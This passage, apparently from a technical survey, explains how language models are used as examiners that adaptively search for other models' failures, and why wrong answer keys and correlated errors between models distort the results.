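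Suppose the parent has 20 visits and β is 0.5. One branch has produced 6 failures in 10 tries, another 1 failure in 2, and the remaining visits went to branches with lower scores. Then

6/10 + 0.5 × √(ln 20 / 10) ≈ 0.60 + 0.27 = 0.87

1/2 + 0.5 × √(ln 20 / 2) ≈ 0.50 + 0.61 = 1.11

The search picks the second branch, despite its lower failure rate, because two tries are little evidence of how often the target model fails there. If the model answers the next question in that branch correctly, the branch's failure rate drops to 1 in 3 and its score to about 0.84. The search then returns to the first branch, which now has a score of 0.88. If the model fails instead, the second branch's score rises to about 1.17 and the search stays there.

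The exploration weight, β, strongly affects which branch the search takes. In this example, any β below about 0.15 would send it straight to the first branch. Huang and colleagues give the value they used only in their code.

GPT-5.2 was the examiner for 12 target models. The starting questions came from five test sets: MMLU, SuperGLUE (language understanding), MBPP (short Python problems), HellaSwag (choosing how a situation continues) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). For each model and test set, the search ran for 100 steps, with one new question per step.

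| Target model | Lowest and highest error rate over the five test sets | Average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | 31–46% | 37% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 35–47% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36–46% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38–54% | 44% |
| Devstral | 44–66% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50–68% | 59% |
| Ministral | 62–70% | 65% |
| Phi-4 | 52–78% | 66% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56–76% | 67% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 64–76% | 69% |
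| Granite 4.0 | 68–83% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71–90% | 80% |

Differences of a few points mean little here. Even with 100 independent questions, the standard error for a single test set could be as high as five points, and these questions aren't independent because many are variations of one another.

New topics made up 82% of one search and 27% of another, with variations making up the rest. Neither was consistently better at producing failures, which gives some support for choosing between them based on results. Going deeper into the tree raised the error rate for four of the five test sets. Questions cost less than ten cents each on average, so the 500 questions for each model cost less than $50.

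Huang and colleagues also ran AutoDetect on Llama 3.1 8B, again with GPT-5.2 as the examiner. Llama's error rates were between 38% and 67% with AutoDetect, compared with 71% to 90% with ProbeLLM. The difference was smallest for MMLU (67% and 86%) and largest for MBPP (46% and 90%).

However, the comparison used a much reduced version of AutoDetect. It started with five ordinary test questions from each set, whereas ProbeLLM started from questions the model had already failed. The reduced version also ran for at most three rounds in total, with three new questions for each suspected weakness. The original writes ten follow-ups for every test point, and those follow-ups raised its failure rate. Huang and colleagues describe the comparison as a point of reference only, which seems right, because it doesn't establish how much of the gap comes from the tree search.

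### How a search gets stuck

Every one of these systems can collect failures without learning much.

| System | What guides the next question | Where it can get stuck |
|---|---|---|
| AutoBencher | Low accuracy on a whole topic | It passes over a narrow gap within a topic the model otherwise knows |
| AutoDetect | Low scores on single answers, within a list of test points | It can't go beyond what GPT-4 thinks of testing or can answer |
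| SEA | Similarity to passages the model failed | It stays near the subjects where it began |
| ProbeLLM | Failure rate plus a bonus for neglected branches | It can count many variations of one mistake as separate successes |

The easiest way to get a high failure rate is to repeat a question the model can't answer, with small changes. Cheng and colleagues saw this when they compared AutoDetect with two other searches on Llama 2 7B. One was OPRO, a general method in which a language model improves a text by looking at the scores of earlier attempts. In the instruction task, OPRO reached a failure rate of 72.9%, compared with 56.8% for AutoDetect's follow-ups. But OPRO kept returning to particular weaknesses, and its questions were more alike in wording (0.41 on a measure of shared word sequences, against 0.25 for AutoDetect). In coding, OPRO's questions were less alike in wording (0.38, against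 0.46), but AutoDetect still spread its questions more evenly over the categories, so a search can vary its wording while testing the same thing.

Huang and colleagues describe a sensible goal for avoiding this. They suggest giving credit for each failure mode only up to a limit m:

value of a search = min(n₁, m) + min(n₂, m) + … + min(n_K, m)

Here n₁ to n_K are the numbers of failures in each of the K failure modes. With a limit of 5, a search that finds 30 failures of one kind has a value of 5, while a search that finds five failures of each of six kinds has a value of 30. ProbeLLM's selection rule uses only failure rates and visits, not this formula, so it treats both searches as equally successful.

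Their mathematical analysis has the same problem. They argue that, as the number of questions grows without limit, the search's average failure rate approaches that of the best area it could have chosen. Even if this holds, a search that always returned to a single weakness would satisfy the theorem. The variety in ProbeLLM comes from the instruction to find new topics in the macro tree, which the theorem doesn't cover.

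A more direct remedy is to reduce the reward for repetition. In the LivingArena tournament, Chen and colleagues give an examiner a full point for each of the first two failures it exposes in a subject area, half a point for the third and 0.2 for any after that. The discount doesn't apply in the last two of the ten rounds. It hardly mattered in practice. As examiner, GPT-5.5 exposed a failure in 23.1% of its rounds and lost a point in the 9.7% where its question was rejected. It would have averaged about 0.134 points per round without the discount, and it actually averaged 0.132. With only ten rounds and six areas to explore, an examiner had little opportunity to keep exploiting one weakness.

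*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) balances exploration with follow-up on failures by scheduling both. It tests agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. When an agent fails in a new way, the system creates three sibling tasks that keep the suspected cause but change the setting. For example, if an agent calculates a total from a spreadsheet but stops without saving the report, a sibling task could ask for a database query with the result saved in a different format. The search then returns to exploring and chooses the category with the fewest accepted tests so far, whatever its failure rate.

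The siblings also help to explain the original failure. When there are at least three, ProbeAgent attributes a mistake to the agent's general behaviour if it recurs in two thirds or more of them, to the particular task if it never recurs, and treats anything in between as weak evidence. The agent gets several attempts at each sibling, three in the main experiments, and the mistake counts as recurring in that sibling if it appears in any one attempt. An agent that makes the mistake only occasionally can therefore still meet the two-thirds threshold. If it makes the mistake independently in 30% of attempts, it has about a 66% chance of making it at least once in three attempts (1 − 0.7³).

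### The search affects the failure rate

The error rate found by an adaptive search depends on the search as well as on the model being tested. Huang and colleagues repeated part of the ProbeLLM study with other examiners, using all the test sets except HellaSwag. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error rate was 31% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the examiner, 44% with GPT-5.2 and 56% with Llama 3.3 70B. On the Python problems alone, it ranged from 20% with Claude to 71% with Llama.

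Llama 3.3 is the weakest of the three models, and a weaker examiner may well write more questions with wrong or ambiguous answer keys. Such questions would also raise the error rate, so the error rate alone doesn't show that Llama 3.3 was the best examiner.

Chen and colleagues' tournament offers a cleaner comparison because a panel checks each question before the target model sees it. Each examiner faced the other nine models. The share of rounds in which it exposed a failure with a valid question ranged from 3.1% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 23.1% for GPT-5.5. The opponents differed slightly, since no model examined itself, but that can hardly explain a sevenfold difference. Rejected questions explain part of it. The panel rejected 30.0% of Claude Opus 4.6's questions, compared with 8.1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Some rejected questions had calculations that contradicted the answer key. For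 others, the examiner found a flaw while checking its question and corrected its reasoning, but submitted the question unchanged.

The error rate also depends on the target model. In ProbeLLM's study of successive OpenAI models, the average error rate fell from 75% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 63% for GPT-4o-mini, 36% for GPT-4.1 and 29% for GPT-5.2. Searches can reveal progress between models if they use the same examiner, starting questions and number of steps.

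### Training an examiner to search

The four systems use ready-made language models with prompts that specify what to look for. Several projects from 2026 instead train the examiner by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with a high reward more likely. Training stores information about the target model in the examiner's parameters, so the examiner doesn't have to infer it again from a list of past results.

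The obvious way to train an examiner is to reward it for questions that the target model answers wrongly. *FuzzingRL* (2026) does this for models that answer questions about images. The examiner starts with ordinary questions about what a picture shows, and its questions become more complicated over several rounds of training. By the end, it concentrates on the kinds of question that the target model is most likely to fail. This is efficient, but it also trains the examiner to repeat itself. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) tries to counter this by having the examiner write all its questions about an image in a single output, so that it takes the earlier questions into account when writing each new one.

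*ANCORA* (2026), which trains models to write and solve problems with formally checked programs, distinguishes two ways training can go wrong. In validity collapse, the share of outputs that pass the checks falls and stays low. In diversity contraction, the outputs keep passing the checks but become increasingly alike. Diversity contraction is harder to notice because the share of valid questions and the failure rate can both look excellent.

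In *ANCORA*'s early experiments, partial rewards for well-formed output repeatedly made the final performance worse and often reduced the variety of the questions. The final system uses checks for well-formed output only to decide whether a question is eligible for a reward. The early runs weren't a controlled comparison, so the finding about partial rewards is more of a practical lesson than an established result.

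An examiner can learn without help from a stronger model. *Ask-E* (2026) trains an examiner with 4 billion parameters to write questions and bases the reward entirely on how 12 other models answer them. All 12 are at or below the examiner's level in mathematics, and the examiner provides an extra check on the answers.

Many trained examiners have a different purpose, which is to produce practice questions for another model, and their rewards reflect this. *π-Play* (2026) has the student model try each question n times. If it succeeds k times, the reward for difficulty is

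(n − k) / (n − 1) if 0 < k < n, and 0 otherwise

With eight attempts, a question that the student solves once earns a reward of 1, one that it solves four times earns 0.57, and one that it solves seven times earns 0.14. A question earns nothing if the student always or never solves it. *D²Evo* (2026) similarly rewards questions if the solver's accuracy on them falls within a chosen range, and gives the examiner real problems of medium difficulty as examples.

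Leaving out the questions that a student never solves makes sense for practice, because many of them are faulty and reinforcement learning can't do much with a question that never produces a correct answer. For an examination, though, it removes some of the most important results. If a model has never learned a fact, it may fail every time, and an examiner trained with this reward isn't rewarded for asking about it. Lai and colleagues' reward for generating hard mathematics problems handles this better, because it gives full marks to a question that the solver always fails, as long as an independent check confirms the answer key.

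## Comparing two models' answers to the same question

Most of the searches described so far record only whether one target model failed. AutoBencher also scores how much several models' accuracies on a topic differ, but it doesn't compare their answers question by question. That comparison makes each failure more informative because it shows whether another model could answer the question. When a stronger and a weaker model answer the same question and there is an answer key, four outcomes are possible.

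| Outcome | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | The question is too easy to tell the models apart | Both remember the question from training |
| Only the stronger right | The weaker model has a gap that the stronger one lacks | Bad luck in a single attempt |
| Only the weaker right | The stronger model has a gap despite its higher average | Luck, or a wrong answer key that happens to match the weaker model's mistake |
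| Both wrong | The question is beyond both models, or they share a misconception | A faulty question or answer key |

The best outcome for an examiner looking for gaps in the weaker model is that only the stronger model answers correctly. Its correct answer shows that a model can solve the question, and its agreement with the answer key makes an error in the key less likely.

A question that exactly one of the two models answers correctly is a separating question. These questions alone determine the difference in accuracy. If the stronger model alone is right on b of n questions, and the weaker model alone on c, then

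difference in accuracy = (b − c) / n

Here b is the number of questions only the stronger model answers correctly, and c is the number only the weaker model answers correctly. With 1,000 questions, b = 80 and c = 50 give an accuracy difference of 3 percentage points, and so do b = 30 and c = 0, so a ranking by accuracy doesn't distinguish the two cases. In the first case, each model correctly answers some questions the other gets wrong. In the second, the weaker model fails every question the stronger one fails, plus 30 more.

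Weaker models sometimes correctly answer questions that the best model gets wrong, but they may have guessed. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right, and at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so at least one other model correctly answered about 24 of the 29 questions that Gemini missed. However, if the other 14 models had all guessed at random, at least one of them would be right on about 98% of such questions (1 − 0.75¹⁴). An examiner therefore has to reword a question and ask it again to find out whether a weaker model knows something that the stronger one doesn't.

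### Comparing without an answer key

Without an answer key, an examiner can only check whether the two answers agree. If the question has a single right answer and the models disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the examiner can't tell which, and both may be. Agreement doesn't show that the answers are right, because the models may have made the same mistake.

Over a whole set of questions, disagreement still gives a minimum for the errors. For models A and B,

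error rate of A + error rate of B = D + W + 2S

If each question has one correct answer, two models' error rates add up to D + W + 2S, where D is the share of questions on which they disagree, W is the share on which both are wrong in different ways, and S is the share on which both give the same wrong answer. If the models disagree on 20% of questions, their error rates add up to at least 20%, so at least one model has an error rate of 10% or more. The disagreement rate doesn't set a maximum, because comparing answers doesn't reveal S, and two models with identical mistakes would never disagree, however many mistakes they made.

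*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes a method that takes less compute than comparing two answers. A second model reads the first model's answer, and the method measures the probability the second model assigns to its wording. Answers with a low probability are more likely to be wrong. On questions from MMLU, GSM8K and a trivia collection, this measure predicted errors better than the first model's own uncertainty did. Like comparing two answers, the method should miss mistakes that both models would make, since the second model would assign those answers a high probability.

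Some evaluations go further and use one model's answers as the answer key for others. Shared mistakes then count as correct answers, and the measured accuracy of the tested model is off by

measured accuracy − true accuracy = S − (share of questions that only the tested model gets right)

Suppose the model supplying the answer key is right on 80% of questions and the tested model on 60%. They share a wrong answer on 10%, and only the tested model is right on 4%. The tested model then matches the key on 66% of questions, so its measured accuracy is too high. A tested model with a true accuracy of 90% might be the only one right on 12% and share a wrong answer on 5%, and so score only 83%. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found this pattern on a public leaderboard. With each model they used as a key, measured accuracy was too high for weaker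 models and too low for stronger ones.

### How often models make the same mistake

How much a missing answer key matters therefore depends on how often models share their mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues measured this for 71 models on 14,042 questions from Helm, a leaderboard run at Stanford. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

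More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A regression on the Helm data predicts that two models, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, will give the same wrong answer about 74% of the time when both are wrong. One pair, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, did so 99.87% of the time, although the researchers knew of no published connection between them.

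Random choice is a low bar, because some wrong options are much more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, therefore set a stricter one. For each pair among 38 models, they estimated the expected agreement from how the other 36 models' wrong answers were distributed on the same question. They then calculated

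excess agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A value of 0 means that the pair shares no more mistakes than expected, and 1 means that it shares as many as it could. Averages over ten test sets ranged from about 0.09 for the pairs whose writing differed most to 0.17 for the most similar pairs, so most of the overlap comes from questions that mislead models in general. Correcting for this expected overlap is right when testing whether two particular models are unusually alike. It makes little difference to an examiner without an answer key, because comparing two models' answers doesn't reveal a mistake they share, even if every other model makes it too.

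High accuracy also produces agreement by itself. If two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and their mistakes are independent, both will be right on 81%. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this and still finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found the largest effect, in a test of newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, they had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses for 400 pairs with a known preference. The three models were 91% to 93% accurate, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The models erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Because there were only two options, judges that were both wrong had chosen the same response.

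If two models each err on 8% of pairs and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.64% (0.08 × 0.08). At 7.7 times that rate, both are wrong on about 5%, and they disagree on about 6%. A comparison without an answer key would then miss nearly as many faulty pairs as it caught.

Wrong labels in the test could explain some of this, because good judges would all disagree with a wrong label. Hossain and colleagues randomly reversed up to 10% of the labels, and the correlation barely changed. But they did this with ten weaker judges, which were wrong on more than a third of the pairs. For models that err on only 8%, a few wrong labels would account for a much larger share of the apparent errors.

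The correlation between these strong models and smaller open ones was only 0.07, which might be a reason to use a weaker model for comparison, but the weaker model makes many mistakes of its own. With error rates of 8% and 34%, the two would disagree on about 35% of pairs, and the weaker model would be wrong in seven out of eight of those. Both would still be wrong on nearly 4% of pairs.

How reliably agreement indicates a correct answer also depends on the subject. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) had four models from different companies solve the same problems: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, all four agreed on 85% of the problems and were right on 99.5% of those. On 60 harder problems from the AIME competition, they never all gave the same wrong answer. A wrong calculation can produce almost any number, so four models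 are unlikely to reach the same wrong one.

When all four models gave the same answer, it was right only 76.9% of the time on GPQA, a set of graduate science questions, and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Some of these shared mistakes look real, such as giving an energy in the usual textbook unit when the question needed another. But the majority answer was right on only 36.9% of GPQA and 45.8% of MMLU-Pro, which is so low for these models that a marking fault seems likely. Such a fault would also make unanimous answers look wrong, so the mathematics results are safer to rely on.

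Comparing models without an answer key suits forecasting, because nobody has the answer yet. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

Comparing more models doesn't solve the problem. In Manrique and colleagues' legal test, models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, a lower score than Gemini 3.1 Pro got alone.

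### Ability and difficulty on one scale

With a key, an examiner still has to choose questions that will separate the two models. The Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, describes which questions those are. It gives each test-taker an ability s and each problem a difficulty d, and assumes that only the difference between them matters:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / [1 + e^(d − s)]

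When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. The formula is easier to use on the rating scale familiar from chess, where a model has a rating R and a problem a rating D:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / [1 + 10^((D − R)/400)]

A model rated 400 points above a problem has odds of 10 to 1 of solving it, or about 91%.

Take two models rated 2000 and 1600, and a problem rated 1800. The stronger model solves it with a probability of 76% and the weaker with 24%. If the attempts are independent, the chance that exactly one succeeds is 0.76 × 0.76 + 0.24 × 0.24, or about 63%. The same calculation for other problems gives

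| Problem's rating | Both right | Only the stronger right | Only the weaker right | Both wrong | Chance of separating them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 97% | 3.1% | 0.3% | under 0.1% | 3% |
| 1400 | 74% | 23% | 2.3% | 0.7% | 26% |
| 1800 | 18% | 58% | 5.8% | 18% | 63% |
| 2200 | 0.7% | 23% | 2.3% | 74% | 26% |

Easy questions almost never separate the models. Of 100 questions rated 1000, about three would separate them, compared with 63 of 100 questions rated 1800.

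In every row, the stronger model alone is right ten times as often as the weaker model alone. The difficulty changes the number of separating questions but not this ratio, which depends only on the gap between the models. An examiner can therefore estimate the gap from the two counts b and c used earlier:

rating gap = 400 × log₁₀(b/c)

With b = 80 and c = 50, the gap is about 82 points. This method works even if the examiner picks only problems of a certain difficulty, whereas the difference in accuracy would change depending on which problems were picked.

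The Rasch model assumes that each language model has a single ability, so it can't represent a weaker model that is better at law. It also assumes that the models' attempts are independent, which is false when they share misconceptions. An examiner that finds a specific gap can exceed the 63%. If the weaker model always fails a certain kind of problem and the stronger one always solves it, every such problem separates them.

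### Writing a question that only one model can answer

*Ask-E* uses this task to benchmark examiners. The examiner is given two solver models and has to write a mathematics question that exactly one of them answers correctly. The 20 solvers are 17 open models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters and three of Google's Gemini Flash models. They form 190 pairs, and each examiner is tested on every pair ten times, which makes 1,900 sessions.

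A session begins with four probing rounds. In each, the examiner writes a question, both solvers answer it, and the examiner sees their final answers with short summaries of their reasoning, but is not told which answer is right. After the four rounds, the examiner writes one final question. Gemini 3.1 Pro solves this question three times to provide the answer key, and the session can succeed only if all three answers agree.

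In one session, Gemini 3.1 Pro examined two solvers, Ministral 3 3B and Qwen3.5-27B. Both solvers correctly answered the first two questions, about remainders and a number sequence. The third asked how many eight-letter strings of A, B and C never contain "AB". Qwen gave the correct answer, 2,584, and Ministral gave 1,393. Both then solved a question about dice. Gemini based its final question on the third, the only one that had separated the solvers, and asked how many six-letter strings of A, B, C and D never contain "AB". Qwen gave the correct answer, 2,911, and Ministral gave 2,397.

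The researchers tested five examiners:

| Examiner | Sessions in which exactly one solver was right |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 37.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.2% |

The standard error is about one percentage point, so the second and third are effectively tied. The less successful the examiner, the more often both solvers answered its final question correctly. The weaker examiners also wrote questions of similar difficulty for a pair of small models and a pair of much stronger ones, while the best examiners wrote clearly harder questions for the stronger pair.

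Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with one small and one large solver, and worst with two large ones. This is roughly what the Rasch model predicts. Under that model, a question of ideal difficulty separates two equally able models only 50% of the time, rising to 63% for a gap of 400 points and 83% for 800. An examiner that only adjusted the difficulty could therefore never get close to 100%, so 44.9% is a better result than it seems.

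The probing rounds matter a great deal. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 50 questions without probing any solvers, and every pair of solvers then answered them, the questions separated the solvers only 16.3% of the time, and both solvers were right 81.7% of the time. But the examiner wasn't told whether it was writing for weak or strong models. Most of the benefit of probing may come from learning how hard to make the question, and much less from finding specific weaknesses like Ministral's. Telling the examiner the solvers' general level without letting it probe them would settle this.

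#### What the scoring rule rewards

The rule that exactly one solver must be right has a weakness. Suppose two solvers are equally able and each solves a certain question half the time. The chance that exactly one succeeds is

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50%

An examiner that always found such questions would score 50%, more than any examiner in the table, without revealing any difference between the solvers. It would get this score even if the solvers were two copies of the same model. Each solver answers the final question only once, with some randomness in its sampling, so we can't tell from a single success which kind of question produced it.

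In a related loophole, the examiner asks the solvers to flip a coin. Gemini 3.1 Pro's three answers for the key guard against this because they would usually differ. Under 1% of sessions failed this consistency check. But it tests only Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a proper problem with a definite answer passes easily even if both solvers get it right only half the time.

*Ask-E* does not require the stronger solver to win. An appendix gives two reasons. Such a requirement would mean trusting an outside ranking of the solvers, which the benchmark is meant to avoid, and a model that is weaker overall may be better at some questions. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was the examiner, the weaker solver was the correct one in 75 of 853 successful sessions (8.8%). For pairs with one solver under 4 billion parameters and the other over 8 billion, the figure was 9 of 288 (3.1%).

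The 8.8% figure suggests that most successes reflect a real difference, though less strongly than a comparison with 50%, the rate expected if every success were a coin flip, would suggest. The "weaker" solver is the one with fewer correct answers on the same ten final questions, which automatically lowers the figure. If two equally able solvers split on five of the ten questions by chance, the one that comes out behind wins only about 31% of those splits on average. If they split on three, it wins 25%, and if they split on one, it wins none. Pairs split on about 4.5 questions on average. Evenly divided wins were most common between similar solvers, which is where the loophole would operate.

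If each solver answers the final question only once, their results can differ by chance. Having each solver answer it ten times and rewarding the examiner for the difference between their success rates would mostly fix this. The examiner would then get little reward when both solvers succeed half the time, and nobody would have to say in advance which solver was stronger.

When Gemini 3.1 Pro was the examiner, it also provided the answer keys, but when the researchers marked everything again with Claude Opus 5, no score changed by more than 0.6 points. The solvers' final answers were limited to 6,000 tokens, and longer answers usually counted as wrong, so some of the differences between solvers may be due to how concisely they wrote.

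### Models that set problems for each other

The solvers in *Ask-E* are mostly small models. *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) had leading models write problems for one another. The format follows a 1535 duel in which two Italian mathematicians set each other thirty problems. Its 19 entrants came from 15 models, four of which entered twice, once with high reasoning effort and once with low. Each entrant wrote 30 problems, five in each of six areas of mathematics, and tried to solve everyone else's.

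Each author model in this contest writes its problems without seeing how the others answer, so the search isn't adaptive. It first writes a prompt for itself, then uses that prompt to write a problem and an answer, and finally makes the problem harder. When any solver's answer differs from the author's, GPT-5.4 examines the problem and the proposed answers, and can correct the answer key or discard the problem. It discarded 11 of the 570 problems, which left 559 problems and 10,062 attempts.

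Although the models were told to write difficult problems, 39% of the 559 were solved by every model that tried them. To find out what the hardening step contributes, the researchers ran the four strongest author models with shorter procedures. The solvers' error rate was 5.1% on problems written in one step, 9.5% with a self-written prompt, and 25.0% with the hardening step as well. Letting the solvers run code reduced the 25.0% only to 21.1%, so most of the difficulty isn't arithmetic. Weaker author models may gain less from hardening, because they have to recognise what would make a problem harder.

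Questions are often hard because they don't reveal which method to use. GPT-5.2 wrote a topology problem full of technical terms, and 17 models solved it by applying standard tools. It also asked how many ways there are to colour the corners of a regular 12-sided polygon with three colours, under a few conditions about neighbours. Only 11 models solved that one, because it required finding a way to count first. Low-rated authors tended to write textbook exercises.

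Xu and colleagues fit the Rasch model to all the attempts. Each entrant's solver rating comes from the problems it solved, and its author rating is the average difficulty of the problems it wrote. Below, "high" and "low" refer to reasoning effort.

| Entrant | Solver rating | Author rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high) | 2268 | 1473 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | 2214 | 1624 |
| GPT-5.2 (high) | 2047 | 1427 |
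| Claude Opus 4.6 (high) | 2043 | 1307 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 1972 | 1123 |
| Grok 4.20 (high) | 1950 | 1020 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (high) | 1944 | 1401 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (low) | 1264 | 1226 |

GPT-5.4 was the best solver, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best author. The other models solved an average of 62.9% of Gemini's problems, the lowest rate for any author. But a problem with Gemini's average rating of 1624 would separate the two best solvers only about 5% of the time, so the ranking at the top depends on a small number of much harder problems.

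The author ratings are less reliable than the solver ratings. Each author rating is based on only about 30 problems, and some of those problems are hard to rate. If everyone solved a problem, the data would fit equally well if it were even easier, so its rating depends largely on the statistical method's penalty against extreme values. Everyone solved 39% of the problems, so the exact author ratings depend partly on the choice of penalty.

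Xu and colleagues also argue that the contest becomes harder as stronger models join. They report that at least one of the three best earlier solvers failed on 27.6% of 275 problems written by the two newest entrants, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, compared with 8.0% of problems written by the others. The figure of 275 can't be right for the contest they describe, because two entrants with 30 problems each write at most 60. The 27.6% is best ignored until someone explains the discrepancy. The two newest entrants also have the two highest author ratings, which supports the claim independently.

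### Do strong solvers make good examiners?

Being good at answering questions helps a model write them. Across the 19 entrants, solver and author ratings have a correlation of about 0.60, and the four best authors are all among the nine best solvers. A model that can't solve hard problems also has trouble judging what makes a problem hard, which is consistent with *Ask-E*, where the weaker examiners wrote questions that were too easy.

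Being good at solving problems isn't enough to make a model good at writing hard ones. Grok 4.20 ranked about sixth as a solver but last as an author. Gemini 3 Flash with low effort was by far the worst solver, but its problems were harder on average than those of Qwen3.5-397B, which was rated 708 points higher as a solver. In *Ask-E*, Qwen3.5-27B without extended reasoning did as well as DeepSeek V4 Pro with high effort.

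The two benchmarks also reward different skills. A problem that nobody solves raises an author's rating in *MathDuels* but counts as a failure in *Ask-E*. The *Ask-E* rule is better suited to exposing a weaker model's gaps, because a problem that defeats every model does little to identify gaps specific to the weaker one. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first on both benchmarks, but the studies cover only mathematics, and models stronger than any of their examiners have since appeared. Someone choosing an examiner today would learn more from a few dozen trial sessions with the target model than from either ranking.

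## Faulty questions and false failures

Trial sessions, like all the results so far, depend on the recorded failures being real. One AutoBencher question asks what happened to ammonoids, extinct sea animals with coiled shells, during the Permian–Triassic extinction. The answer key, "suffered a selective extinction pulse 10 million years before the main event", describes something that happened earlier. If a target model correctly answers that ammonoids nearly died out, the judge will probably mark it wrong because the answer doesn't match the key.

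A false failure is a correct or defensible answer marked wrong because of a fault in the question, the answer key or the judge. When Li and colleagues had people check AutoBencher's questions, about 5% had a wrong key. This seems acceptable given the error rates of 1% to 5% they cite for human-written datasets. It is much less acceptable to someone who reads only the failures, because nearly all the questions with wrong keys end up there.

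### How 5% becomes 34%

Suppose an examiner writes 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong answer key, and the target model's true error rate is 10%. The model is marked wrong on nearly all 50, because a correct answer never matches a wrong key and a wrong answer rarely does. It also fails 95 of the other 950. Wrong keys therefore account for 50 of about 145 failures, or 34%.

In general, if e is the rate of wrong keys and w is the target model's true error rate, then

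share of false failures = e / [e + (1 − e)w]

| Wrong keys (e) | True error rate (w) | Failures per 1,000 questions | Failures due to wrong keys | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 525 | 50 | under 10% |
| 5% | 10% | 145 | 50 | 34% |
| 12.7% | 10% | 214 | 127 | 59% |
| 5% | 2% | 69 | 50 | 72% |

The problem gets worse as the target model improves, because the model makes fewer real errors while the wrong answer keys remain. The formula slightly overstates the share, since the model would have answered some of those 50 questions incorrectly even with the right keys. If we count only correct answers that the judge rejects, the 34% falls to 31% and the 59% falls to 53%.

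The denominator is the error rate that the examiner measures, so dividing the rate of wrong keys by it gives an estimate of the share of false failures. In AutoDetect, 12.7% of the reference answers in a sample were wrong. Llama 2 7B had a measured error rate of 69.0%, so about 18% of its failures would be false. Llama 3 70B had a measured error rate of 21.5%, so about 59% would be false. These estimates assume that wrong keys were equally common for both models and that the judge never accepted a correct answer despite a wrong key, so the true shares may be somewhat lower.

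### Broken questions look like discoveries

Adaptive search makes this worse. Suppose an examiner writes ten questions on each of 20 topics. On 19 topics, the answer keys are right and the target model fails 10% of the questions. On the last topic, the examiner has misunderstood a convention, so every key is wrong and the model fails all ten questions. Of the 29 failures, 10 are false, which is again 34%.

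If the examiner now writes half of its 200 questions on the topic with the highest error rate, it finds 100 false failures there and only 10 real ones elsewhere, so 91% of the failures are false. The measured error rate rises from 14.5% to 55%, which makes the search look very successful.

ProbeLLM's selection rule doesn't guard against faulty questions, because it favours branches with a high failure rate whatever the cause. When the examiner varies a failed question by changing a name or a property, an ambiguity in the original can carry over to every variation. The examiner works out a new answer key for each variation, which should prevent some repeated errors. But the search also starts with questions from existing test sets that the target model has already failed, and faulty questions are especially common among those.

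### What the audits checked

Four of the systems come with some check on the quality of their questions.

| System | Who checked | Where the sample came from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | Three annotators | 150 questions, 50 from each task, not selected for failure | 98.0% of questions reasonable, 87.3% of keys correct, 88.7% agreement with the judge |
| AutoBencher | Crowd workers, and PhD students for mathematics | Questions in general | About 5% wrong |
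| ProbeLLM | Five annotators | Questions from both search trees, not selected for failure | 93.6% answerable, 96.4% unambiguous, 93.6% of keys correct |
| MathDuels | GPT-5.4 | Only problems where at least one solver's answer differed from the key | 11 of 570 problems excluded |

The three human audits estimate e, the share of all questions that are faulty. None of them directly measures how many failures are false, which someone reading the failures needs to know.

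Some audits were also stricter than others. AutoBencher's crowd workers read a paragraph that GPT-4 Turbo had picked from the source article and decided whether it supported the answer key. If the paragraph didn't contain the answer, they got the whole article. This check catches a key that contradicts its source, but not one that leaves out other correct answers, so the question about Ford's wages would probably pass. The error rate was about 3% in mathematics and economics and about 7% in history and science.

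In the AutoDetect audit, the annotators agreed only moderately about which keys were correct (a kappa of 0.44, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), so the 87.3% is a rough figure. Accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones both lower the 88.7% agreement with the judge, so we can't tell from it how many correct answers the judge rejected.

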